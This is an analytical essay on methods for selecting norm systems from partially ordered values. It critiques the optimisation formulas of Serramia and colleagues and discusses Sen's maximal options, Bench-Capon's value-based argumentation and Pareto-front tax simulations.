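The three weights wᵣ, w_c and wᵥ add up to 1 and express how much the authority cares about each criterion. Representation counts the candidate norms that the system stands for, including those that its norms generalise, and R is the total for all norms that no other norm directly generalises. The system may not cost more than the budget, b. To keep an empty system from getting credit for saving the whole budget, y is 0 if the system is empty and 1 if it contains any norms. V is the total score of all the candidates and is meant to put value support on the same scale as the other criteria.

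The authority therefore has to supply many numbers, and some of them have side effects. Because the program divides costs by the budget, a larger budget makes every cost matter less. In the 2017 version of the border example, a form for locals costs 2, and representation and cost have equal weight. Adding the form to free crossing gains 0.1 for representation. With a budget of 5, it loses 0.2 for cost, so it isn't worth adding. With a budget of 10, it loses 0.1, which cancels the gain, and with any larger budget it is worth adding.

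The random numbers affect these trade-offs even when the authority has ranked every value. Suppose it ranks one value above another. With uniform draws, the higher value's score is more than double the lower one's in half of all runs, and more than ten times as large in one run out of 18. A norm that promotes the higher value may therefore be worth its cost in one run but not in the next.

### How a value without a place in the ordering fares

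When two values are incomparable, the random numbers determine which one gets the higher score. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge this and that the optimal solutions are not all equally likely. They do not specify how to draw the random numbers, so the calculations below assume that each is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

In the three-value example, v1 is above v3, and v2 is incomparable to both. The scores are ε₁ + ε₃ for v1, ε₂ for v2 and ε₃ for v3, so v2 outscores v1 if ε₂ is greater than ε₁ + ε₃. The three random numbers are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The points that meet this condition form a pyramid with a base of area 1/2 and a height of 1, so its volume is 1/6. The probability that v2 outscores v1 is therefore 1/6, although v2 is above v1 in one of the three completions.

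| Position of v2 | Probability with random scores | Probability if all completions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Above v1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Between v1 and v3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Below v3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The norms a, b and c promote v1, v2 and v3, and the choice is between {a, c} and {b}. If the norms only promote values and do so fully, {b} wins when ε₂ is greater than ε₁ + 2ε₃. The pyramid for this condition has half the base of the pyramid for v2 outscoring v1, so the probability is 1/12. In half of the runs in which v2 outscores v1, {a, c} still wins because c adds the score of v3. For example, if the draws are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 for v1, v2 and v3, then v1 scores 0.5 and {a, c} scores 0.8, so {b} wins with a score of 0.9. If the last draw is 0.4 instead, v1 scores 0.6, still below 0.9, but {a, c} scores 1.0 and wins.

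The probabilities are low because a value scores higher when others are below it. v1's score is its own random number plus the score of v3, while v2's score is only its own random number. Part of this advantage is reasonable, since the authority has placed v1 above another value but has not done so for v2, and v1 is above v2 in two of the three completions. But the formula makes the advantage much larger than that, and the difference grows with the number of values below v1. The next table assumes that the values below v1 are incomparable to one another and that v2 is incomparable to everything.

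| Values below v1 | v2 above v1, with random scores | v2 above v1, if all completions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/120 | 1/5 |

A different distribution would change the exact figures but couldn't remove the bias. In the three-value example, v2 can outscore v1 only if its random number is the highest of the three, which has a probability of 1/3 whenever the draws are independent and from the same continuous distribution. That number must also exceed the sum of the other two.

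The list of values therefore affects the result in ways the authority probably doesn't intend. Suppose the authority adds a fourth value that no norm promotes, directly below v1 and incomparable to v2 and v3. This value is irrelevant to the choice between {a, c} and {b}, but it raises v1's score, and the probability of {b} falls from 1/12 to 1/48. The formula can also count a value twice. If v1 is directly above two values that are both directly above a fourth, v1 receives the fourth value's score once through each of them.

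Running the program many times would not solve the problem. In 1,000 runs, {a, c} would win about 917 times, but that large majority would come from the formula and not from anything the authority believes, because the authority has no view on how v2 compares with the other values. If the aim is to draw lots, it would be fairer to pick one of the completions at random, with equal chances for each.

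Serramia Amoros later returned to rankings for a similar reason, arguing that a partial order requires arbitrary assumptions about values it does not relate. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues extend this objection to numerical methods in general and describe assigning utilities as potentially difficult and arbitrary. The random scores are clearly arbitrary, but that comes from this particular formula, which a partial order doesn't require.

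### Free movement and safety without a ranking

In the seven-norm border example, the choice is between {n1}, which permits free crossing, and the systems with three safety norms. If the authority declines to compare free movement with safety, the two values score ε₁ and ε₂, with no other values to add.

If only promotion counts, {n1} scores ε₁ and three safety norms together score 3ε₂. {n1} wins if ε₁ is more than three times ε₂, which has probability 1/6. The method treats the two values evenly, but the result still favours safety because safety has three compatible norms. With m compatible safety norms, {n1}'s probability of winning would be 1/(2m), which is 1/2 only when m = 1.

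This changes when norms can also demote values. In the 2018 paper's version of the example, free crossing has a support rate of −1 for safety, and every safety norm has a rate of −1 for free movement. With the same rates here, {n1} scores ε₁ − ε₂ and each safety norm scores ε₂ − ε₁. If ε₁ is greater, each safety norm has a negative score, and combining all three lowers the total further. {n1} therefore wins whenever ε₁ is greater, which happens with probability 1/2.

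The table gives the probability that {n1} wins for each judgement the authority could make. It compares the total scores without dividing them by V.

| Authority's judgement | Only promotion counts | Demotion also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement above safety | 1/4 | 1 |
| Safety above free movement | 0 | 0 |
| Equal, settled by a coin toss | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Incomparable | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The first row shows the limits of the promise to respect every stated preference. Free movement always scores higher than safety, but the safety norms still win three times out of four if only promotion counts. In 2020, Serramia and colleagues made this a central objection to their earlier method, though their version of the objection used a fixed 1 instead of the random numbers.

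Counting demotion removes the problem here, but only because the support rates are so extreme. Showing an ID, passing a security check and filling in a form might restrict free movement only slightly. If each of these norms demotes free movement by 0.1 instead of 1, while free crossing still totally demotes safety, {n1} wins with a probability of about 0.16 when the values are incomparable, slightly lower than if only promotion counted. The result depends heavily on numbers that the authority may find hard to estimate.

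### An error in the 2018 border example

Serramia and colleagues reuse the five-norm border example from 2017. They rank free movement above safety and use values as the only criterion. Norm n1 permits free crossing, n2 requires passport registration, n3 requires a form from everyone, n4 requires one from locals, and n5 requires one from visitors. They report the same two optimal systems as in 2017, {n1, n4} and {n1, n5}.

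These do not follow from the formula. Safety scores ε₂ and free movement scores ε₁ + ε₂. With the support rates in the example, n1 scores (ε₁ + ε₂) − ε₂ = ε₁, and each of the other norms scores −ε₁. So {n1} is the best system, with a score of ε₁, while {n1, n4} and {n1, n5} both score 0, the same as having no norms.

The reported answers were right in 2017, when norms could only promote values. They would still be right under the 2018 formula if demotion didn't count, since a form for locals would then add to the score of free crossing. The random numbers prevent ties between values, but different norm systems can still tie. The two systems here would tie because n4 and n5 promote the same value to the same degree.

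The normalisation causes a second problem. V is the sum of all the candidates' scores, which in this example is ε₁ − 4ε₁ = −3ε₁. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the systems, so a solver following the formula literally would choose the worst ones. These are {n2, n4} and {n2, n5}, which each contain two safety norms even though the society prefers free movement. The order also reverses with seven norms when demotion counts and free movement has the higher score. One remedy is to define V as the sum of the absolute values of the candidates' scores, which is positive whenever any candidate has a nonzero score.

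### How fast a solver finds an answer

The experiments in the 2018 paper tested whether a solver could handle long lists of norms. The first set left values out and gave representation and cost equal weight. Serramia and colleagues generated problems with about 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms and varied the structure of the generalisations, the number of exclusive pairs and the budget. They did 100 runs for each of 270 combinations of settings, or 27,000 runs in total.

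The ratio of generalisations to exclusive pairs had the largest effect on solving time. Generalisations make a problem easier because choosing a general norm rules out all the norms below it, which leaves the solver with less to check. The hardest problems had no generalisations and took, on average, at most 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Raising the budget slowed the solver only slightly.

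The second set of experiments added values to this hardest structure, with equal weights for all three criteria. For each pair of values, the researchers picked one of four relations at random: the first above the second, the second above the first, equal, or unrelated. They also varied how the norms were spread over the values. The table gives median solving times for some of these settings.

| Setting | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
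|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 s | 6.28 s | 199.39 s |
| Norms assigned to values at random | 1.67 s | 6.82 s | 227.27 s |
| 20% of norms support the most important values, 80% the least important | 1.67 s | 6.37 s | 190.91 s |
| Number of values per norm varies widely | 1.59 s | 6.14 s | 204.97 s |

Values made little difference to solving time, and every median was under four minutes. With 5,000 norms, assigning values to norms at random raised the median by 14%. When most norms supported unimportant values, the solver was slightly faster than without values because it could discard low-scoring norms early. Problems were harder to solve when many norms had similar scores.

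These results show that the method is fast enough to use, but not that it chooses good norms. The researchers recorded only solving times, and because the norms were randomly generated, there was no correct answer to compare the solver's choice against. They also set every support rate to 1 for simplicity, so no norm demoted anything and the sign problem with V could not appear.

The experiments also did not test how the method treats incomparable values. When there are many values, two with no direct relation are usually connected through others, so these orderings probably had few real gaps. A more informative test would solve the same problem repeatedly with new random numbers and count how often the selected norms change. If they rarely changed, the authority could let random numbers fill the gaps without much risk. In the border example, with the two values incomparable and demotion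 counted at full strength, a new draw would reverse the choice between free crossing and the safety norms half the time.

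## The case for keeping the gaps and returning several answers

If an authority fills the gaps in its value system with random scores and runs the program once, it gets a single answer and no sign that the opposite answer fits its preferences just as well. It could instead leave the gaps, discard only the norm systems that its stated preferences rule out, and examine the rest.

### Best options and maximal options

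The main argument for this approach comes from the economist Amartya Sen. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. When someone can compare every pair of options, the best options and the maximal options are the same. When the ranking has gaps, two incomparable options can both be maximal although neither is best.

In an old story, a donkey stands between two haystacks, can't decide which is better, and starves. If it cannot compare the haystacks, it has no best option. But both haystacks are maximal and starving is not, so the donkey has good reason to eat from either. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) calls this kind of predicament decisional inescapability, because people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options. In *Reason and Justice*, his 2016 lecture to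 the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Sen argues that reasoning about a choice can be complete without identifying a best option. Sound reasoning can end with a partial order and a maximal option that is not best.

One argument for ranking every value is that an authority that enacts {b} acts as if v2 mattered more than v1 and v3 together. Sen's view weakens this argument, because on that view the authority only has to believe that no available norm system is better than {b}.

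If "better than" is transitive, a finite list of options always contains a maximal one. A search can start at any option and keep moving to a better one until there is none. Transitivity prevents a return to an earlier option, so the search must stop, and it can only stop at a maximal option. An authority that looks for maximal norm systems will therefore always find at least one, even if no system is best.

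Returning only one answer can also obscure who is responsible for the choice. In the three-value example, any reason for choosing between {a, c} and {b} has to come from outside the authority's value system. If a program picks one without comment, the people who live under the norms may think the authority made a considered judgement about v2 when it did not.

### Three kinds of answer

A lifting rule turns each completion of the value system into a ranking of norm systems. The examples here use the lexicographic procedure of Serramia and colleagues. A sound norm system can then qualify in three ways:

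- **Best under every completion.** No sound system ranks above it, however the authority fills the gaps.
- **Best under at least one completion.** At least one way of filling the gaps puts no sound system above it.
- **Undominated.** No other sound system is at least as good under every completion and better under at least one.

Researchers who study elections with incomplete ballots use the first two ideas under the names "necessary winner" and "possible winner".

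If the authority has ranked none of the values and each norm promotes one value, domination is simpler to test. One system dominates another exactly when it has at least as many norms for every value and more for at least one, because every value comes first in some completion.

If a system is the only best one under some completion of the value ranking, it is undominated. But an undominated system need not be best under any completion, as the four-norm border example by Serramia Amoros shows if free movement and safety are incomparable.

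| Norm system | Norms for free movement | Norms for safety | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free crossing, no baggage scans | 2 | 0 | Free movement comes first |
| Free crossing, baggage scans | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Passport checks, no baggage scans | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Passport checks, baggage scans | 0 | 2 | Safety comes first |

All four systems are undominated. The two mixed ones are never best, because they rank behind the permissive system when free movement comes first and behind the restrictive system when safety comes first. An authority that can't rank two values may well want a compromise, but a list of only the systems that are best under some completion of the ranking would leave out both mixed systems.

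The mixed systems lose under every completion partly because completions have no ties. If the authority also considered ranking the two values equally, all four systems would be best under that ranking. But allowing ties would not always make a compromise best. If the permissive and restrictive systems had three norms each and the mixed systems still had two, the mixed systems would lose even under a tie, though they would remain undominated. An authority that wants to see the compromises should therefore ask for the undominated systems.

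### The two examples

The three-value example has three completions. {b} is best under the one that puts v2 first, and {a, c} is best under the other two, so neither is best under all three. Both are undominated and the other three sound systems are dominated, so the answer is "{a, c} or {b}".

Although {a, c} is best under two of the three completions, this is not a reason to prefer it, since the authority has not said that the completions are equally likely. The count also depends on irrelevant values. If the authority adds a fourth value that no norm promotes, below v1 and incomparable to v2 and v3, there are eight completions, and {b} is best under two of them. Its share falls from a third to a quarter, but the list of answers stays the same, whereas with the random scores the same addition changed the odds of the outcome itself.

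In the seven-norm border example, {n1} is best when free movement comes first, and the six systems with three safety norms tie for best when safety comes first. None of these seven systems is best under both completions, and all are undominated. They are also the only full systems, so the authority could have found them without considering values. This is to be expected, because it has made no judgement about the only two values.

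Some gaps don't affect the choice. Suppose that in the three-value example a and c exclude each other, while b is compatible with both. The choice is then between {a, b} and {b, c}. Both promote v2, and the authority ranks v1 above v3, so {a, b} is best under every completion.

### Arguments and audiences

Argumentation researchers have worked out a similar idea in detail. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, starts from disputes in which both sides accept the facts. For example, some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side may agree that the other's policy would have the promised effect, so the dispute is about which value matters more.

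In Bench-Capon's model, each argument promotes one value, and some arguments attack others. An audience is an ordering of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. We find the arguments acceptable to an audience by accepting every argument that faces no successful attack, removing the arguments these defeat, and repeating with the rest. If the audience ranks every value strictly and no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that promote the same value, there is exactly one acceptable set of arguments.

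An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if only some do, and indefensible if none does. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, to save his life. There are four arguments:

- A (life): Hal may take the insulin to save his life.
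- B (property): It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he does not infringe her rights.
- D (life): Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty.

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A.

| Audience | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|
| Life above property | A, B, D |
| Property above life | A, C, D |
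| No preference stated | B, D |

Both audiences with a preference accept A, so they agree that Hal may take the insulin. They disagree about C, the argument for compensation. In the last row every attack succeeds, because nobody has stated a preference that would block it. D defeats C, so B is accepted and defeats A. An argument can therefore be rejected when the ordering has a gap, even though it would be accepted whichever way the gap was filled.

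A different convention for gaps gives a different result. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017), an attack succeeds only if the audience ranks the attacker's value at least as high as the target's. For complete rankings this is equivalent to the 2003 definition, but when there is a gap between the two values, the attack fails. D then no longer defeats C, and the accepted arguments are A, C and D. Checking every completion of the ranking avoids the choice between the two conventions. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) takes this approach. It allows an audience to be any partial order but tests arguments against the "specific" audiences, which are strict total orders. In its example with three values and six specific audiences, every argument is acceptable to at least one audience and two are acceptable to all six.

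### From arguments to norms

Bench-Capon and Modgil connect this work to norms. They want software agents to reason about the values that norms serve, so that an agent in an unforeseen situation can justify following or breaking a norm. An authority choosing among candidate norms has a different problem. The method below extends Bench-Capon's definitions to that problem and has not been published.

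Each completion of the authority's value system serves as an audience. A norm may belong to all the systems that are best under some completion, to only some of them, in which case it is disputed, or to none. In the version of the three-value example where a and c exclude each other, a and b belong to every best system and c to none, so the authority can enact a and b and drop c. In the original version, all three norms are disputed, as are all seven in the border example. On a long list, this sorting would let the authority enact the undisputed norms at once and deliberate only about the others.

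The attacks translate less directly. One can treat each norm as an argument for enacting it and let mutually exclusive norms attack each other. In the three-value example, this gives {b} when v2 ranks first and {a, c} under the other two completions, as before. With one norm per value and no relation except exclusivity, the two methods always agree, because both take the norm for the most important value, drop any norms it excludes and continue down the ranking.

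In the border example, the ID norm and the passport norm are substitutable, so they would have to attack each other too. Because both promote safety, they form a cycle within a single value, and Bench-Capon's guarantee of a single acceptable set no longer holds. Bench-Capon also gives each argument only one value, whereas a norm can promote several. *Preference based argumentation* generalises the theory to arguments that promote several values.

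One of Bench-Capon's observations does apply to norms. An argument under attack can be acceptable to every audience only if there are fewer values than arguments, since otherwise some audience ranks the attacker's value highest. Likewise, if each norm promotes a different value and the authority has ranked none of them, any norm can be in a best system when its value is ranked first, so two mutually exclusive norms are always in dispute. Agreement across completions requires shared values or some stated preferences.

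Checking every completion can take a long time, because k values give k! audiences. A program can quickly work out what a single audience accepts, but Dunne and Bench-Capon (2004) prove in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* that deciding whether at least one audience accepts a given argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether every audience does is coNP-complete. No known method solves all cases of either problem quickly.

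Their proof for the first problem translates a logical formula into arguments. Each variable gets two values, whose order determines whether the variable is true or false. Some audience accepts a particular argument exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and finding such an assignment is a standard hard problem. According to Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, both problems stay hard even under very severe limits on the pattern of attacks.

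Finding the best norm system can be hard even under one completion when many norms promote the same value. But the maximum number of completions is the factorial of the number of values, so a list of 1,000 norms that promote three values has at most six completions to check. Dunne and Bench-Capon add that a real dispute involves only a few audiences, so it is seldom necessary to check all the possible ones.

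### Values with no ranking at all

An authority can also give up ranking the values and ask only which options are undominated across them. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) does this for norms with adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate. Its method treats each value as a separate quantity to maximise and searches for the Pareto front, the set of settings that no other setting dominates. Compromises matter more here than in the border example because the numbers vary continuously. A completion that put one value strictly first would select a setting that maximises that value, even if giving up a tiny amount of it would greatly improve the others.

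The test case is a simulated tax system adapted from work by Montes and Sierra. It has 200 citizens in five wealth groups of equal size, and some citizens evade tax. In each round, the government collects taxes, fines the evaders it catches, adds 5% to the money and shares it out. The system has 12 numbers to set: a tax rate for each group, a share of the money for each group, the rate at which the government catches evaders, and the fine.

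The first scenario has two values. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness is highest when every evader ends up in the poorest group:

fairness = 2 × P(a citizen is in the poorest group, given that the citizen evades tax) − 1.

The second scenario adds three values, each held by one wealth group. The richest group wants a large share of all wealth, the second-richest wants a large gain from the redistribution, and the poorest wants a low tax rate for itself.

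Riad and colleagues compared four evolutionary algorithms. Each keeps a population of candidate settings and, over 500 generations, combines and alters them and retains the better ones. The table gives averages over 30 runs. Hypervolume measures how much of the space above the worst known point the solutions cover, so higher is better. IGD+ measures how far the solutions fall short of the best front that the four algorithms found between them, so lower is better.

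| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

With two values, NSGA-II had the best averages, and most of MOMBI2's solutions were dominated. With five values, MOEA/DD came first on both measures, though its lead over MOMBI2 on hypervolume was not statistically significant. None of these algorithms is guaranteed to find the whole front or to return only undominated settings, so the government's options depend partly on which algorithm it uses.

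The five-value results also show that being undominated is a weak requirement. The setting with the most equality scored 0.9996 on that value and left the richest group with 20% of all wealth, which is its equal share. Another setting on the front gave the richest group 99.9% of all wealth and lowered equality to −0.60. No setting dominates it, because none does better for the richest group. If one group values its own wealth above all else, a list of undominated settings will include that group's ideal setting.

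The 2023 paper leaves the final choice to the decision maker. In a workshop version, Riad and colleagues let the citizens vote. Each citizen picks one of the adjustable numbers at random, gives it most of the weight, and votes for the setting with the highest weighted total. This does not measure support for the values, because a citizen who picks the tax rate votes for the setting with the highest rate for their own group. In the five-value scenario, the winning setting taxed the poorest group at 70.5% and the richest at 37.1%, although the poorest group valued only a low tax rate.

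For two values, the workshop version compares its results with two settings that Montes and Sierra found by maximising one value at a time.

| Source of the setting | Fairness | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra, maximising equality | 0 | 0.95 |
| Montes and Sierra, maximising fairness | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Riad and colleagues, first setting | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Riad and colleagues, second setting | 0 | 0.93 |

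Riad and colleagues' first setting is a real compromise that neither of the earlier settings dominates. Their second setting is dominated, since Montes and Sierra got more equality with the same fairness. However, the comparison may not be like for like. The model caps the catch rate at 50% and requires the redistribution shares to add up to 100%, but the two new settings have catch rates of 92% and nearly 100%, and shares that add up to about 276% and 269%. Unless Riad and colleagues reported these numbers on a different scale, both settings break the model's rules.

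### Choosing from the list

The list of answers can be short enough to use even when there are many completions, because many completions lead to the same answer. Ten unranked values have 3,628,800 completions. If each value has one norm and all ten norms exclude one another, there are only ten best systems, each of which is best under 362,880 completions.

The list of best systems can still grow quickly. Suppose that 20 unranked values have one norm each and the norms form ten separate exclusive pairs. A best system keeps one norm from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. An authority can choose among them without reading the list, by answering ten independent questions about which norm to keep. It doesn't need the whole list to check a proposal either. If it has ranked no values and each norm promotes one value, it can have a solver look for the largest sound system with at least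 as many norms for every value as the proposal. The proposal is undominated exactly when the solver finds no system larger than it.

Another objection is that someone still has to choose one of the answers. *Value-based Argumentation* raises a similar objection to argumentation without values, where the more permissive rules allow either side of a dilemma but give no reason to prefer one. Sen replies that either choice can be reasonable, but an authority may still want a procedure for choosing.

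A secondary criterion such as cost could be used to choose among the norm systems that remain on the list. Used only there, cost can never override a stated preference between values, whereas it can in the weighted sum of the 2018 method. In the border example, though, free crossing is probably the cheapest option, so cost would in effect decide between free movement and safety.

It could also ask one more question, though some questions are much more useful than others. In the three-value example, comparing v2 with v1 always settles the choice, while comparing v2 with v3 settles it only if v3 turns out to be more important. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values critical for an argument if some audience with that order accepts the argument and no audience with the reverse order does. In the same sense, "v2 above v1" is critical for b. They prove that recognising critical pairs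 is in general even harder than the two acceptance problems, and doubt that it is worth the effort. With only three values, however, it is easy to find the critical pairs by checking the completions.

Dunne and Bench-Capon suggest inferring people's preferences from the arguments they accept. Someone who accepts two arguments with different values, although one attacks the other, must prefer the value of the attacked one. An authority could similarly be asked to compare {a, c} and {b} instead of abstract values. If it prefers {b} and accepts the lexicographic procedure, it has placed v2 above v1. However, a different lifting rule might explain the same choice with a different order of values.

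If the authority still has no view, it can draw lots among either the systems or the completions. Drawing one of the seven border systems at random selects free crossing with a probability of 1/7, only because the other six are versions of the safety package. Drawing a completion raises the probability to 1/2. In the four-norm border example, however, drawing a completion never selects a compromise, while drawing a system selects one half the time.

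Repeated choices can also leave the authority with a worse system than it started with. Suppose it starts with {a, c} and later replaces that with {b}, which is not worse. If it then replaces {b} with {a}, which is not worse than {b}, it ends up with a system that is worse than {a, c}. This can only happen if the authority considers amendments one at a time, because {a} is not maximal when {a, c} is also available. The authority can prevent it by comparing each proposal with every sound system, or at least with the ones it has already given up.

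## Whether a more important value should outweigh any number of lesser ones

An authority that has ranked all its values still has to decide what the ranking means. If it ranks free movement above safety, it may mean that safety matters only when two norm systems serve free movement equally well, which leads to lexicographic rules such as anti-lex-cel. Or it may mean that free movement has more weight, so that a norm for free movement beats a similar norm for safety but can lose to several safety norms together, which leads to weighted sums.

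A weighted sum requires more information, because the authority has to know how much more important one value is than another and how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. But the sum can take the size of gains and losses into account.

### The 2020 objection to adding up scores

In 2020, Serramia and colleagues applied their 2018 method to the seven-norm border example, with free movement ranked above safety. They replaced the random number in each value's score with 1, which makes free movement worth 2 and safety 1, as under the 2017 formula. The set {n3, n4, n5} therefore outscores {n1} by 3 to 2. They conclude that the method goes against the authority's stated preference because it favours values that many norms support.

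This calculation counts only promotion, whereas the 2018 method also counts demotion. In Serramia and colleagues' 2018 border example, each norm totally demotes the value it doesn't promote, so free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each safety norm scores 1 − 2 = −1. The three safety norms together score −3, so {n1} is selected.

With the random numbers restored, {n1} still wins every time if demotion counts, but a quarter of the time if only promotion counts. The objection therefore applies to the 2018 method without demotion, but not to the method as the 2018 paper applied it to a border.

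It would still apply if the safety norms did less harm. Suppose free crossing fully demotes safety, but each safety norm demotes free movement only by a degree d. If free movement has a value of 2 and safety a value of 1, free crossing scores 1 and the three safety norms together score 3(1 − 2d). Free crossing wins only if d is greater than 1/3, and showing a passport probably restricts free movement less than that.

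In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues make a more general objection that doesn't depend on ignoring demotion. They call a norm mediocre if it neither promotes nor demotes the most important values but gets a small positive score for promoting less important ones. Enough mediocre norms will outscore one norm that promotes the most important value. If that norm scores 100 and each mediocre norm scores 0.5, for example, 201 mediocre norms outscore it. No fixed set of weights can prevent this however many norms there are.

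Whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking means. The authority has said that free movement matters more than safety, but not that one norm for free movement is better than three for safety. The 2020 paper derives the second claim from the first using its axiom of order dominance, which ranks a single norm above any set of worse ones. Someone who thinks of importance as a weight that adds up across norms would reject that axiom.

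The 2020 method also adds up scores when it solves the problem, but its weights depend on the other candidates. Its integer program gives free crossing a weight of 7 and each safety norm a weight of 1. If someone proposes another safety norm, the weight of free crossing rises to 8. Serramia Amoros calls methods that score each norm separately evaluative, and methods that judge it against the other candidates comparative. He argues that only comparative methods can guarantee that an excellent norm beats any number of mediocre ones. This is true if the list can be of any length. If the authority knows that the list will never exceed 1,000 norms and records only whether a norm promotes a value, steep enough fixed weights would also guarantee it.

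### Labels for strong and weak effects

Serramia Amoros extends the 2020 method so that it can represent harm and distinguish large effects from small ones without numbers. The authority chooses a set of labels ordered from best to worst, with a neutral label in the middle and equally many on either side, such as high promotion, promotion, neutral, demotion and high demotion. It then gives each norm one label for each value.

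A procedure called multi-criteria lex-cel turns the labels into a ranking of norms:

1. It groups equally important values into classes.
2. For each class and each strength of label, it counts the values that the norm promotes with that strength and subtracts those that it demotes with that strength.
3. It lists the results, starting with the most important class and, within each class, with the strongest labels.
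4. It compares the lists of different norms lexicographically.

If a norm strongly promotes one value and strongly demotes another that is equally important, it scores 0 for strong labels, the same as a norm that affects neither. Effects cancel out only if they have the same strength and concern equally important values. A norm that strongly promotes one of four equally important values and weakly demotes the other three scores (1, −3) for strong and weak labels. It still ranks above a norm that scores (0, 0), because strong labels are compared first.

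Serramia Amoros screens out harmful norms by adding an invented norm, n₀, that is neutral towards every value, so its list contains only zeros. A candidate counts as beneficial only if it ranks above n₀, which means the first nonzero number in its list is positive. The method drops all other candidates, uses anti-lex-cel to rank sets of the remaining norms, and selects the best sound set with the same kind of integer program as before.

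### The hospital example

Serramia Amoros compares three methods on the rules for admitting patients to a hospital. The two values are the right to life and austerity, and the right to life ranks higher. The table shows the labels and numerical degrees for the four candidate norms.

| Norm | Effect on right to life | Effect on austerity |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everybody | High promotion (1) | High demotion (−1) |
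| Deny everybody | High demotion (−1) | High promotion (1) |
| Admit the young | Promotion (0.7) | Demotion (−0.2) |
| Deny the elderly | High demotion (−0.8) | High promotion (0.8) |

The effects of admitting the young are smaller because young people are less likely to need a hospital and cost less to treat. "Admit everybody" excludes both denial norms, and "deny everybody" excludes both admission norms. "Admit everybody" also generalises "admit the young", and "deny everybody" generalises "deny the elderly", so a sound system can't contain both norms from either pair. The only sound system with two norms is therefore "admit the young, deny the elderly".

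The yes-or-no method of 2020 selects that system. It counts the admission norms as promoting the right to life and the denial norms as promoting austerity, but ignores any harm the norms do. Each admission norm weighs 3 and each denial norm weighs 1, so the pair totals 4, while "admit everybody" totals 3. As a result, a hospital that ranks life above saving money turns elderly patients away.

The authority could have removed "deny the elderly" from the list first, but then "admit everybody" and "admit the young" would tie, because the method can't represent that "admit everybody" does more for the right to life.

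The numerical method in the thesis gives the right to life a weight of 2 and austerity a weight of 1. "Admit everybody" scores 2 − 1 = 1, and "admit the young" scores 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. Adding "deny the elderly" would lower the second score to 0.4. The highest-scoring system is therefore "admit the young" alone, which leaves the hospital with no rule for elderly patients.

The graded method uses the labels. In the next table, each pair of numbers gives the result for strong labels first, then for weak labels.

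| Norm | Right to life | Austerity |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everybody | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Admit the young | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Neutral norm n₀ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Deny the elderly | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Deny everybody | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both denial norms rank below n₀, so the method drops them. "Admit everybody" ranks above "admit the young" and the two can't be combined, so the method selects "admit everybody". Serramia Amoros considers this the right answer and presents the example as evidence against adding up numbers.

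### How much more important the right to life has to be

The numerical method's answer depends on the weight of 2 assigned to the right to life. If austerity has a weight of 1 and the right to life has a weight of w, "admit everybody" scores w − 1 and "admit the young" scores 0.7w − 0.2. Choosing "admit everybody" over "admit the young" gains 0.3 on the right to life and loses 0.8 on austerity, so it scores higher if w is greater than 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67.

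| Weight of the right to life | Best norm system |
|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Deny everybody |
| 0.44 to 1 | Admit the young, deny the elderly |
| 1 to 2.67 | Admit the young |
| Above 2.67 | Admit everybody |

Since the right to life ranks above austerity, w must be greater than 1, so only the last two rows are possible. With these degrees, no weighted sum that respects the ranking would lead an authority to deny admission to the elderly. An authority that considers the right to life three times as important as austerity would choose "admit everybody", which is also the graded method's result.

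The weight of 2 comes from applying the 2017 formula to classes of equally important values instead of single values, not from anyone's judgement about hospitals. If the authority adds a third value between the right to life and austerity, the weight of the right to life rises to 4 and "admit everybody" now wins by 3 to 2.6, even though none of the four norms affects the new value. The example is therefore a better argument against using this formula than against adding up scores.

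Tied values also cause a problem because the formula counts each class only once. If ten equally important values rank below the top one, each has a weight of 1 and the top one has a weight of only 2. A norm that fully promotes three of the lesser values then outscores a norm that fully promotes the top one.

The graded method has a similar weak point, because a single label determines the outcome in this example, just as the weight of the right to life does in the numerical method. The graded method labels a degree of 0.7 as promotion and a degree of 0.8 as high promotion. If the authority decided that admitting the young also highly promotes the right to life, the two admission norms would tie on that value, and "Admit the young" would win because it does less harm to austerity. Labels may well be simpler to assign than numbers and less prone to bias, as Serramia Amoros argues, but the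 result still depends on one of them.

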